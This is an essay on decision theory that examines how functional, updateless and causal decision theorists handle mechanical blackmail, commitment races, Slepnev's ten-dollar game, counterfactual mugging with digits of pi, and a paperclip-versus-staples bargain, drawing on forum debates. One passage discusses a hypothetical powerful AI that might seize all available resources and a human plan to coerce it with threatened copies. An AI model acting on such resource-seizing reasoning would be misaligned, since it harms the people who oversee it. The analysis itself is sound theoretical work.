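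### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Now suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. An agent who would pay still gets a letter every time.

- Paying costs $1,000.
- Refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000.

She should therefore refuse if *e* is below 0.1% and pay if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs $900 on average and their agent refuses. They then write that she would pay at 0.011%, which must be a misprint, because refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They probably meant 0.11%, at which it would cost $1,100.

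Newcomb's problem requires much less accuracy from the predictor. With the usual prizes, an agent should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, as Soares points out in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Mechanical blackmail reverses the stakes, since a correct forecast saves the refuser only $1,000 and a mistaken one costs her $1,000,000.

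In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the damage. For the AI system facing the virus, the threshold is two thirds if the damage is exactly $150 million, so the system should refuse even if the researcher misjudges most refusers. For a demand of $1 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage, the threshold is one in a million.

This calculation is the same whether refusers receive letters because the blackmailer is fallible or because he is one of a few who threaten everybody. If one blackmailer in 500 threatens everybody and the rest predict perfectly, refusing costs $2,000 on average, and the agent should pay.

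One forum participant suggests that an agent who worries about being exploited could refuse at random, just often enough that blackmail makes no money. This blackmailer also loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so he breaks even if she refuses once in 1,001 times. If she refuses slightly more often, he should leave her alone, and a letter sent by mistake will cost her about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would cost if she always refused. But this fails if he can foresee the outcome of her random choice, because he will then send letters only when she is going to pay, which is nearly always.

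### A letter that has already arrived

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse to pay never receives a letter. Several forum participants conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether an agent with a letter should pay, because either she is going to pay or she hasn't actually received one. They think one can only ask what kind of agent she is.

Others reply that predicting what an agent would do is different from asking what she should do, and that the second question makes sense even for a situation that never arises. An FDT agent needs it to make sense, since she escapes blackmail only because her decision procedure has an answer to it. Denying that the question makes sense is also much less convincing if the blackmailer is fallible, because some agents who would refuse to pay then do receive letters.

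Schwarz finds it odd that FDT assesses refusal by considering scenarios in which nobody refuses. When the agent supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", she imagines a world without a letter, where there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz infers that FDT must be about what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if the agent refused, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this correction without changing their verdict, but it makes even plainer that the theory depends on supposing that a function has an output it may not have.

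#### The argument for accepting the letter

In Schwarz's own case, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin the agent and demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The agent is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so the usual reason for refusing, that paying once invites further demands, doesn't apply. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, because she is already being blackmailed and avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table". He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

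However, he may not disagree with FDT about his example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent pays the $1 unless the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million.

The disagreement is clearer with the original sums and an error rate of one in 10,000. A refuser who receives a letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She loses $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she should still refuse, because a policy of refusing costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Schwarz counts only what she can still obtain, as he does when the agent sees that box B is full.

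A critic on LessWrong similarly argues that because the problem begins after the letter has arrived, nothing the agent does can put her in a world where it never arrived. The critic concludes that she should treat the letter's arrival as settled and pay.

One reply is that an earlier act can depend on a later one. The blackmailer sent the letter before the agent responded, but he sent it because of how he expected her to respond. The critic can grant this and still say that once the letter has been sent, it is too late for the agent to use that dependence.

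Another reply is that if an agent yields, as the critic advises, other people could work out which facts she treats as settled and arrange them to suit themselves. A blackmailer who knows that she treats the arrival of a letter as settled only has to send one. If she treated only signed contracts that way, he would look for a way to get one signed.

Someone who gives this reply concedes that an updateless agent may eventually have to treat some things as settled, but thinks a blackmail letter is a poor example. The reply gives a good reason not to be known as someone who yields, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which facts an agent can safely accept. It also won't persuade anyone who distinguishes the right act from the right kind of person to be, as MacAskill does when discussing Bomb.

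#### Commitment without functional decision theory

Another forum participant defends refusing to pay without claiming that it is a good decision at the time. An agent who hears about the blackmailer well in advance could build a device that prevents her from paying, persuade herself that the gods punish people who pay, undergo hypnosis, or adopt FDT. Each method deters him equally well, provided it actually stops her from paying. The best plan would be to commit to refusing and then pay anyway if a letter came, but nobody can carry out that plan against a good predictor, because an agent who would pay when the letter came is not committed to refusing.

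On the commitment account, an agent who refuses may be making a bad choice now because of an earlier arrangement that was still worth making. An FDT agent would say instead that she is free to pay and has good reason not to. The two agents act alike if both prepared for the letter. They may act differently if neither had thought about blackmail before it arrived, because FDT still gives the same reason to refuse and the commitment account gives none.

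Schwarz suggests a third way to produce agents who refuse, by changing what they want. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit, so she refuses even if she follows causal decision theory. In mechanical blackmail, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her, the difference between the two losses. Blackmailers would learn to avoid her, as they avoid the FDT agent. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured such feelings, and says that for a world like ours he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others.

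The proud agent acts differently from the FDT agent when the blackmailer is unreliable. At an error rate of 1%, the FDT agent pays, since refusing would cost her $10,000 on average. The proud agent still refuses, because she values revenge in itself and isn't trying to influence a forecast. Schwarz's proposal therefore explains how refusal could be rational for some people, but it does not show that refusal is rational for an agent who cares only about the money.

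### When the blackmailer commits first

Mechanical blackmail favours the agent because the blackmailer predicts her response and threatens her only if the threat will work. He could instead decide to threaten her whatever he predicts, and leave her to adapt to him. The table shows what each combination costs.

| Blackmailer's policy | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only if he predicts payment | She loses $1,000 and he gains it | No threat, no loss |
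| Threaten whatever he predicts | She loses $1,000 and he gains it | Each loses $1,000,000 |

If she takes his policy of threatening everybody as given, she should pay. If he takes her refusal as given, he should threaten only people who will pay. Each does best by settling on a policy that the other must take as given. If neither gives way, they end up in the bottom right-hand corner. People who work on these theories call this a commitment race.

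The blackmailer doesn't have to threaten every refuser. If he were known to threaten one in 500 regardless of his prediction, the FDT agent would calculate that refusing costs $2,000 on average and would pay. Since everybody pays, he never has to carry out a threat. An agent who takes his error rate as given therefore rewards him for having a higher one.

#### Earlier in time

Functional decision theorists deny that whoever acts first wins. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of their case called retro blackmail, in which the researcher copies the AI system's original source code, and the system then has a chance to modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Both know all this, and the system would prefer to become one that refuses blackmail.

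A causal decision theorist doesn't make the change, because she regards the version of her that the researcher is studying as independent of what she does now. If that version would pay, the researcher will release the virus whether or not she makes the change, and she will then want to be able to pay. She might spend up to $49 million to avoid the modification, because paying after the virus is released saves her $50 million. A UDT agent reasons that the version under study will reach the same conclusion she does, so she can deter the researcher even though he copied her code first.

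Soares and Fallenstein also apply their proof search to a simplified version in which the agent can't self-modify. The agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. The search finds a proof that refusing leads to no loss but finds no such proof for paying, so the agent refuses.

The proof exists only because the researcher's decision depends on a forecast of the agent. If he releases the virus regardless of the forecast, both actions lead to a loss, and the best result the search can prove is a loss of $100 million from paying. The agent therefore pays him, even though it is the same agent that defeats the original researcher.

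The blackmailer may also be a machine that somebody built to make threats because they expected agents to pay. If the agent considers only the machine, her policy has no effect on whether it threatens her, and she should pay as she would to escape a natural hazard. If she also considers why somebody built it, her policy may affect whether such machines exist, which is a reason to refuse. As with the weak predictor, the FDT formula can recommend paying or refusing, depending on whether her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the builder's choice.

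#### A game about dividing ten dollars

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a better predictor ends up adapting to a worse one. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither receives anything.

One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate him completely. He knows little about UDT agents except that they predict very well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any larger number would earn it nothing. He writes 9, the agent writes 1, and he gets nine times as much money. He has less reason to try for 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would lose nothing by denying him the money too. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the agent's predictive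 power harms it.

The human can gain by demanding more even if the agent is not a perfect predictor. A participant in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* analyses a smaller game in which the numbers go up to 3. Writing 1 gets the human $1 for certain. Writing 2 gets him $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if it doesn't. He should therefore write 2 if the agent is right more than half the time.

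Another participant asks why the agent doesn't modify itself to always write 9. If the human knew this, he would do best to write 1. But if he still believes that powerful predictors give way, he will also write 9, and neither will receive anything.

A less greedy agent could insist on an even split and write 5 whatever the human does. Suppose a proportion *s* of humans always write 9, and the rest can predict how the agent will play and choose the number that earns them the most. An agent that insists earns nothing from the stubborn humans and $5 from the others, who write 5, so it earns 5 × (1 − *s*) dollars on average. An agent that adapts earns $1, because everybody writes 9 against it. Insisting therefore earns more if fewer than 80% of humans are stubborn.

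#### Whether refusal can be a general rule

The best response to one stubborn opponent therefore depends on which other opponents the agent might meet and how they would react to its policy. Soares gives the example of a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against the rock should defect if nothing else exists, but should cooperate if there are only a few such rocks and the world is full of players who cooperate only with agents that would also cooperate with the rock.

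Still, he expects advanced agents of this kind to refuse almost all threats. His example is a plan to influence a powerful AI system that might otherwise seize all available resources. People commit to running many copies of the system later, if they survive, and to giving those copies low rewards unless the original shares its resources. Soares thinks the plan fails, for reasons that depend on why the people would carry it out.

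People who make a threat may hope that it will work. An agent that refuses to give in removes that hope, and so their reason for making the threat. Soares insists that they would have to see clearly that the agent won't give in, and then spend their resources on punishing it anyway. He thinks they have already lost if they defend the plan by saying that it might work.

They may instead punish the system for reasons unconnected with what it does. Giving in would then gain it nothing.

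The difficult case is somebody who really would carry out a useless threat but would hold back if the system gave in. Soares concedes that it might make sense to yield to such a person if nobody else would respond by becoming the same way. But he expects that many would, damaging their own judgement so that they couldn't be deterred and then hiding what they had done. He presents this as a strong guess about the opponents an agent will meet, not as something the theory implies.

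In mechanical blackmail, whether the agent should refuse to pay depends on a guess about how many blackmailers her refusal would deter. Refusing costs her $1,000,000 for every blackmailer who would threaten her regardless. Paying costs her $1,000 for each of those blackmailers and for each additional one her policy attracts. Refusing is therefore better only if it deters more than 999 blackmailers for each one it can't deter. With the different stakes that Soares and Fallenstein chose, refusing would break even if it deterred one blackmailer for every two it couldn't. An agent can therefore have good reason to refuse demands that are large relative to the threatened damage and pay those that are small, even if she faces the same blackmailers in both cases.

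In an older forum discussion, one participant tried to avoid this by making the rule conditional. He suggested that the agent refuse only blackmailers who can model her accurately, since her policy can influence only them. He saw that a blackmailer who could do this might pretend that he couldn't, and that blackmailers could also adopt a rule of never letting the chance of payment affect whether they make a threat. If they were known to follow that rule, refusing would no longer deter them. Another participant replied that the agent doesn't need to know her opponent perfectly. She only needs some evidence about him and to be aware that he has a motive to mislead her. This advice is reasonable, but it replaces a general rule with a judgement about each opponent.

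### Telling a threat from an offer

Anyone who wants to refuse threats and still accept good bargains has to tell them apart. In Soares's sense, someone who makes a threat tries to get another person to do what he prefers by committing to harm her if she does something he dislikes, even though harming her would hurt him too. Mechanical blackmail fits this description, because publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 too. If a newspaper would buy the material from him, publication might cost him nothing, and his demand would look more like an offer to sell his silence.

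XOR blackmail fails to fit for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this.

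An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be proof that her house is sound. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse. A payer receives the letter whenever there are no termites and loses $1,000 each time for nothing. A refuser receives it only when there are termites, which her refusal did not cause. Paying buys only evidence that the house is sound, since the predictor has no power over the damage and so can't threaten the agent with it. FDT also advises refusing in mechanical blackmail, but in that case the agent's policy determines whether she is in danger, rather than just whether she gets a letter.

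A definition proposed in the older forum discussion doesn't mention the sender's costs. It has three conditions.

1. Somebody has made the agent worse off than she would have been by default.
2. She can now do something that is better for him or something that is worse for him.
3. In the short term, she would prefer the one that is better for him.

If the first condition fails, he has either done her a favour or left things as they were, and she shouldn't punish him. If the third fails, she faces no temptation.

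Whether a move counts as a threat under this definition depends on the default. In Slepnev's game, the human who writes 9 leaves the agent $1. This is an offer if the default is not playing, because the agent ends up $1 better off, but a threat if the default is an even split, because it ends up $4 worse off. The rules of the game don't determine which default is right. Two players who both regard an even split as the default can agree on what counts as a threat, but a player who thinks he is entitled to more will regard the other's insistence on 5 as a threat.

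One critic in that discussion suspected that "blackmail" is only a name for demands people have already decided to refuse. He also asked what it means to suppose that the blackmailer never made contact. The blackmailer made contact as the result of a definite process of reasoning, so supposing otherwise may be logically inconsistent, and anything follows from an inconsistency. The proposer answered that one should imagine the smallest change that would have kept the blackmailer from writing, such as a tap on his brain. The critic agreed that people reason this way successfully, but asked why a hypothetical world should guide a decision in the actual one. Defining "blackmail" this way therefore also requires the missing account of logical counterfactuals.

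The proposer then tried to avoid the word "blackmail". He called an action sacrificial if it lowers the agent's payoff while the other party's action stays the same. A policy of sacrificial actions is workable if following it leads others to expect it, because they can watch the agent or predict her. It is worth having if she gains more from their expecting it than she loses by the sacrifices. People call some of these policies "not giving in to blackmail", but on this view the label has no special importance for decision theory.

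The critic objected to the first step. If the other party's action depends on a prediction of the FDT agent's, she can't change her own action and assume that his stays the same. A causal decision theorist can make that assumption and finds that refusing loses her $999,000, but an FDT agent facing a perfect blackmailer doesn't make it and finds that she loses nothing by refusing.

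## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin: the case for and against paying

An agent can gain by refusing blackmail, because a blackmailer who foresees her refusal will leave her alone. In counterfactual mugging, she must decide whether to pay for a benefit she already knows she won't receive.

### The ordinary coin

Vladimir Nesov described the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts she would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin has landed tails.

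Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent $100 and brings her nothing. Nesov removes the easier reasons to pay by stipulating that she first hears of the game after the toss, so she had no chance to commit to paying, and that she will never meet Omega again.

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* points out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar case in 2007. Every day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. If the gods reward people who are generous to beggars, she has an ordinary reason to be generous that Nesov's agent lacks, because she will be on the road again tomorrow.

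Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the $100. An agent who follows the FDT formula still counts the heads case, so she values paying at $4,950 and hands over the money.

Yudkowsky's theory at the time did not recommend paying, although he thought the agent should pay. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a July 2009 post about problems he couldn't solve, he discusses a version with a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize. He held that paying is the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But the agent already knows how the coin fell when Omega asks, and he had no formal way to make her decide as if she didn't. Less than a month later, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which uses counterfactual mugging as its first example. His agent never explicitly updates on the coin, so it still takes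 the heads case into account when it chooses.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether this was a solution. One defender of paying imagined Omega saying, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse." The defender argued that anyone who heard this would wish she were the sort of person who pays, which requires paying when the time comes. Another reader answered that Nesov's agent already knows the coin fell against her, so wishing to be a payer is no use to her now.

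The calculation favours paying any sum below the prize, and the same reasoning seems to apply to things other than money. In one commenter's version, Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people, because it would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads. Someone replied that an agent who seemed to receive this request should sooner conclude that she had gone insane, but he felt less uncomfortable about complying when he imagined a world in which everyone knew Omega and had seen it keep such promises. Some of the resistance to paying may therefore come from disbelief in the story.

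Another objection involves No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the agent's probability, before she meets either, that she will meet No-mega instead of Omega. With Nesov's sums, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. If the agent dismisses No-mega because she has met Omega, she needs to explain why she may not also dismiss the heads case because she knows the coin's result. Her best defence is that she thought No-mega unlikely from the start, whereas she would have given heads a probability of one half.

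*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents an equivalent problem in which nobody makes a strange offer. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she plays, then estimates the probability that it is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars if his estimate is *p*. If the card is Low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob estimates one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To get this lower average, she has to give up 25 cents when her card is Low to reduce her loss in the case where she draws High.

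### A digit of pi

In September 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks her for $100 because that digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit.

Nesov treats the logical coin as the same problem as the ordinary coin. He thinks the logical version should dispel the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not. One of his reasons is that the position of the digit can serve as the coin. The 10,001st digit is 5, so the agent would have won if Omega had asked about that one.

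This reason works only if Omega might have asked about a different digit. If Omega picked the position at random, there is a possible world in which it picked the 10,001st, and the agent who pays gives up $100 for the sake of that world. This is an ordinary counterfactual mugging with some arithmetic added. The problem is harder if Omega was always going to use this digit, because the agent would have won only in a world where pi has a different expansion.

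A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and what was special about the digit if the agent can calculate it. Nesov answered that the value of one distant digit affects very little else that the agent believes, so she can imagine it being different without changing the rest. The parity of a small number is involved in almost everything she knows about arithmetic, so it is much harder to imagine that being different. He saw this as a difference of degree and was willing to extend the idea to facts of any kind.

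### The argument from writing a successor

Slepnev presented the best-known argument for paying in March 2012, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* and in the discussion of one of Dai's problems. In the argument, Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even and offers $10,000 if it is odd.

1. An agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
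2. For an AI system, making a commitment amounts to writing a successor.
3. Suppose that an AI has to write a program, P, that will face Omega. The AI cannot compute the digit now, but P will be able to. The AI receives P's winnings and bears its losses.
4. The only thing about P that matters is whether it pays when asked.
5. If P would pay, the AI wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If P would refuse, the AI neither wins nor loses. Choosing between the two programs is the same as accepting or declining a bet on the digit.
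6. An AI that thinks odd and even equally likely accepts this bet, so it writes a P that pays. By the first premise, the AI should also pay if it faces Omega itself, even after it has proved that the digit is even.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a "stupid" agent that should pay because it can't compute how the logical coin fell. The AI that writes P resembles this agent. The successor argument is meant to show that an agent that can compute how the coin fell should also pay.

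#### Whether the AI should bet

The sixth premise assigns a mathematical statement a probability of one half, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. Slepnev wondered whether his argument shows only that assigning such a probability is strange. A commenter replied that it is reasonable for someone who hasn't done the calculation, much as an early physicist could reasonably be confident in Newton's laws.

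This premise is hard to give up. An AI that declined the bet would turn down a chance to win $10,000 at a risk of $100, with no information about whether the digit is odd or even. It should accept unless it is more than 99% sure that the digit is even.

#### Whether the choice is a single bit

The AI effectively has only two programs to choose from, one that pays when Omega asks and one that refuses, even though P could compute the digit and act on the result. One commenter proposed making P's response depend on the digit, just as a plan can depend on a later observation. Another pointed out that this gains nothing here. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so P can infer the parity from the request. A program that pays only on an even digit therefore pays whenever Omega asks, and one that pays only on an odd digit never pays.

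The first commenter accepted that there is only one choice to make, but thought the AI should choose to refuse. The commenter argued that if Omega asks, the digit is even, so the odd case in which paying would have been rewarded doesn't exist. Slepnev first thought this reply refuted his argument, but then decided it didn't, because the AI writes P before it knows whether Omega will ask. The request is evidence P may receive later, and a program that refuses whenever Omega asks earns nothing whether the digit is even or odd.

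#### What the AI knows when it writes the program

The argument depends on the AI not knowing the digit when it writes P. If it can compute the digit first, it can write a program that would pay if the digit is odd, and collect $10,000, or one that refuses if the digit is even, and lose nothing. Before the calculation, this plan has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than writing a program that would pay without first computing the digit. So an AI with spare time should calculate first, as one participant said he would.

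If only P has the same information, the AI is worse off when P uses it. A P that refuses to pay because it knows the digit earns the AI nothing, while a P that ignores the digit earns it an expected $4,950. Agents in "agent simulates predictor" lose money in a similar way, by acting on a calculation that the other party has already predicted they would use. The successor argument therefore shows at most that an agent should pay if somebody fixed its policy while still uncertain about the digit. How early the policy should be fixed is a separate dispute.

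#### Whether the bet is fair

The fifth premise assumes that Omega has a definite answer to what P would do if an odd digit were even, which some participants deny. It also assumes that Omega didn't choose the digit to win. One reader of Nesov's post noticed that Omega could pick a digit it knew to be even and take money from anyone who pays.

Nesov replied that Omega isn't trying to win and runs the game regardless of the result. If an agent instead thinks there is a chance *s* that Omega deliberately chose an even digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − *s*) − $100*s*, which is positive as long as *s* is below about 98%.

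One critic of the successor argument was willing to pay if Omega tossed a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit would cost the agent money, even if the mathematical fact looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. This is a limited concession, because the winning world then has the same mathematics as the actual one and differs only in how the coin fell. A reply in the same discussion removes the coin by stipulating a single world in which Omega's program always uses the millionth digit. The critic then asked where the program came from.

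#### Whether the AI should do what it would have its successor do

The argument depends mostly on its first two premises. A participant asked whether anyone had proved that doing what one would have committed to is the best strategy. The answer was that no strategy is best in every possible world, since a world could punish agents for making commitments at all. Even a defender of the principle, who thought it much better than the alternatives, expected believable exceptions such as "agent simulates predictor".

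The second premise is open to the objection that MacAskill and others make to FDT's verdict in Bomb. A program may have no good reason to pay, even if it was sensible to write it to pay. One commenter in the 2012 discussion separates the question of what kind of AI to write from Dai's question of which theory a person should follow. He thinks the answer to the first very probably includes giving the AI fixed probabilities for mathematical statements, but he finds the second question much harder.

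An updateless decision theorist closes this gap by requiring reflective consistency. She already accepts that requirement for the ordinary coin, so she cannot easily reject it merely because a digit has replaced the coin. Someone who keeps the $100 in the ordinary case has no such commitment and can reject the first premise. The successor argument therefore has much less force against people who refuse to pay in both cases than against people who pay for the coin but refuse for the digit.

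### Serving an impossible world

Slepnev found his own conclusion startling. If it is right, the AI must always use the probabilities for mathematical statements that it had when its designer wrote it. It would have to keep accepting bargains that help its counterparts in worlds where a digit of pi has another value, even after proving that no such worlds exist. He asked whether an agent should care about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after it has calculated that 2 + 2 = 4.

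The example is somewhat unfair to his argument, because nobody who could write an AI would be unsure what 2 + 2 is. As a commenter observed, even a causal decision theorist would not have committed in advance to losing money on so simple a fact, so the first premise doesn't require paying. The successor argument applies to facts that were in doubt when somebody set the policy. A more powerful successor may find those facts as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, but only because it is more capable.

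Functional decision theorists also can't easily object to impossible suppositions in general, because their own agent makes one whenever she compares her options. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty of reasoning this way as technical rather than philosophical. They add that the agent only needs to answer questions such as how a prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output, not evaluate every impossible supposition.

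But their defence doesn't settle whether to pay. In Newcomb's problem, the agent supposes an impossible output to compare it with her other option, and her choice then brings her a real million. The agent whose digit is even gives up a real $100, while the $10,000 exists only under the supposition. One can accept that the supposition makes sense, and even that Omega can work out its consequences, and still not want to spend money on what happens in it.

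#### Locating oneself and learning what exists

The most careful argument for refusing is based on a way in which a digit might differ from a coin. In the usual picture of UDT, an agent begins with a fixed collection of possible worlds and some degree of concern for each. It uses observations only to learn which of these worlds it is in. When the coin lands tails, the agent learns that it is in the tails world, but the heads world stays in the collection and the agent cares about it as much as before. So the agent can keep following the plan that was best for the whole collection.

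A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that a mathematical discovery differs from an ordinary observation. A closed box may be full in some possible worlds and empty in others, so an agent who opens it learns which kind of world it is in. A working calculator shows the same digit of pi in every possible world, so an agent who reads it learns which worlds were possible in the first place, but nothing about which of them it is in. If the digit is even, no world with an odd digit was ever possible, and the $10,000 was never available in any world. The commenter therefore leaned towards keeping the $100.

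He was less sure how an agent should act on this in general. The value of a whole plan now changes as the agent carries it out, because on reaching one branch the agent may learn that others were impossible. The agent can foresee at the start how each discovery would change its valuation, so it can judge the same plan from several points of view. He didn't know how to balance them, and called this a new problem that breaks UDT's assumptions.

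The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because Nesov's original post asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic. If the laws of physics and the state of the universe long ago guaranteed tails, a heads world needs either different laws or a different past. UDT includes such a world because the agent could not rule it out. Anyone who excludes the odd world because it was never possible has to explain why possibility, rather than the agent's earlier uncertainty, determines which worlds go into the collection. The commenter saw no clear dividing line and thought that it depends on which worlds the agent starts with.

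Another participant gave an example that blurs the distinction between empirical and logical ignorance. Suppose a safe contains some ordinary fact about the world, and the agent can open it only by solving a mathematical problem. Her ignorance of the contents then feels just like her ignorance of the solution. The example shows that the two kinds of ignorance can affect a bet in the same way, as Slepnev's sixth premise requires. It doesn't show that she should treat them alike after she opens the safe, because a world with different contents is still conceivable in a way that a different solution is not.

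A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require caring about impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent altered so that its calculations always return "even", then an agent who calculates "even" can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, the digit is really odd, and her payment earns the original $10,000. She can therefore pay while believing that mathematics could not have been otherwise. But her reason depends on Omega's method and on doubt about her own arithmetic, so it disappears if the fact is simple enough for her to trust her calculation completely.

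### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev was responding to a case that Dai had posted a week earlier in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. The case replaces Omega's money with a bargain between two agents, one that values only paperclips and one that values only staples. Omega tells the paperclip maximiser that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore put it in control of a universe that can yield either 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, the staples maximiser would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples. The paperclip maximiser checks the digit and confirms that it is odd.

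The staples maximiser now asks for control of the universe. It argues that both would have agreed to exchange control before either knew the digit.

| Millionth digit | Whoever has control keeps it | Whoever has control hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips | 10<sup>20</sup> staples |
| Even | 10<sup>10</sup> staples | 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips |

A paperclip maximiser that thinks odd and even equally likely expects 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> paperclips from keeping control and 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> from the exchange, ten billion times as many. The staples maximiser's figures are the same, but in staples. However, the paperclip maximiser now knows the digit, so it knows the exchange would give it no paperclips.

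Dai doesn't endorse either answer. If the staples maximiser is right, agents should honour deals they would have made before they learned facts they now know, and Dai asks how far this goes. The paperclip maximiser might also have to honour a deal it would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. He also asks whether, if the staples maximiser is wrong, it would be a mistake to agree to the exchange even before calculating the digit, when the exchange looks much better.

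He also gives a practical example. Two people are building an AI together and have to decide how much weight it will give each person's goals. They don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve either of them. They could fix the weights now, although these will probably look wrong later, or let the AI work out a bargain when it knows more. The staples maximiser's reasoning implies that they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

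#### A prisoner's dilemma that knowledge destroys

One participant compared the case to a prisoner's dilemma. The agent that wins control can cooperate, which gives the loser 10<sup>20</sup> units of what the loser values, or defect and take 10<sup>10</sup> for itself. While neither agent knows which of them has won, each does better if both are disposed to cooperate. Once the winner knows it has won, it gets nothing by cooperating and 10<sup>10</sup> by defecting, and the loser has nothing to offer it. Judged beforehand, learning the digit therefore makes the situation worse, whichever digit turns up. The participant noticed the resemblance to "agent simulates predictor". Dai agreed, but thought the right answer was clearer in that problem.

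The same discussion contains an argument for keeping control that doesn't rely on commitment. Agents in different situations can coordinate by setting aside whatever they don't both know, choosing a joint strategy, and applying it to their own circumstances. After a coin toss, the agent who sees heads and the one who sees tails differ only in the result they saw, so they set it aside. But two agents who can both calculate the millionth digit share that knowledge and don't need to set it aside. They can use the fact that the digit is odd when choosing their joint strategy, and then they give no weight to the even case.

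This argument depends on whose knowledge one includes. The two maximisers in the actual universe both know that the digit is odd. But the deal was supposed to benefit the paperclip maximiser in a universe where the digit is even, and the agents there would have calculated that it is even. If they are among the agents who coordinate, the digit is not common knowledge and they all have to set it aside after all. In a later comment, one participant considered this case, which has four agents, two of them impossible. He had already changed his mind more than once, and he concluded that he no longer knew how to make decisions in such cases. Dai said he was in a similar state.

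#### Bringing in other games

Another reader thought the paperclip maximiser should hand over control for a different reason. If the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough, similar games take place many times, and the staples maximiser has control in about half of them. A paperclip maximiser that cooperates can expect those staples maximisers to cooperate too, and each of those games will actually result in 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips. Slepnev made the related point that about half of Omega's digits will favour the agent.

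If the other games exist, this is a good but ordinary reason to cooperate, because the benefits come in games that are actually played. The opponent in that exchange accepted the argument but objected that it changes the question, which was about one game with one digit. The argument doesn't show that an agent should make sacrifices for an impossible world.

The exchange also requires more trust than Omega's offer. The problem stipulates that Omega is honest, so an agent who would pay can count on the reward in the other case. The paperclip maximiser has to believe that the staples maximiser would have handed over control if the digit had been even. Dai took it as implied that the two maximisers reason alike, and agreed that trading with an unknown algorithm would be pointless.

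### When payers gain whichever way the coin falls

A symmetrical variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, avoids the main objection to paying. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Agent's policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
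|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

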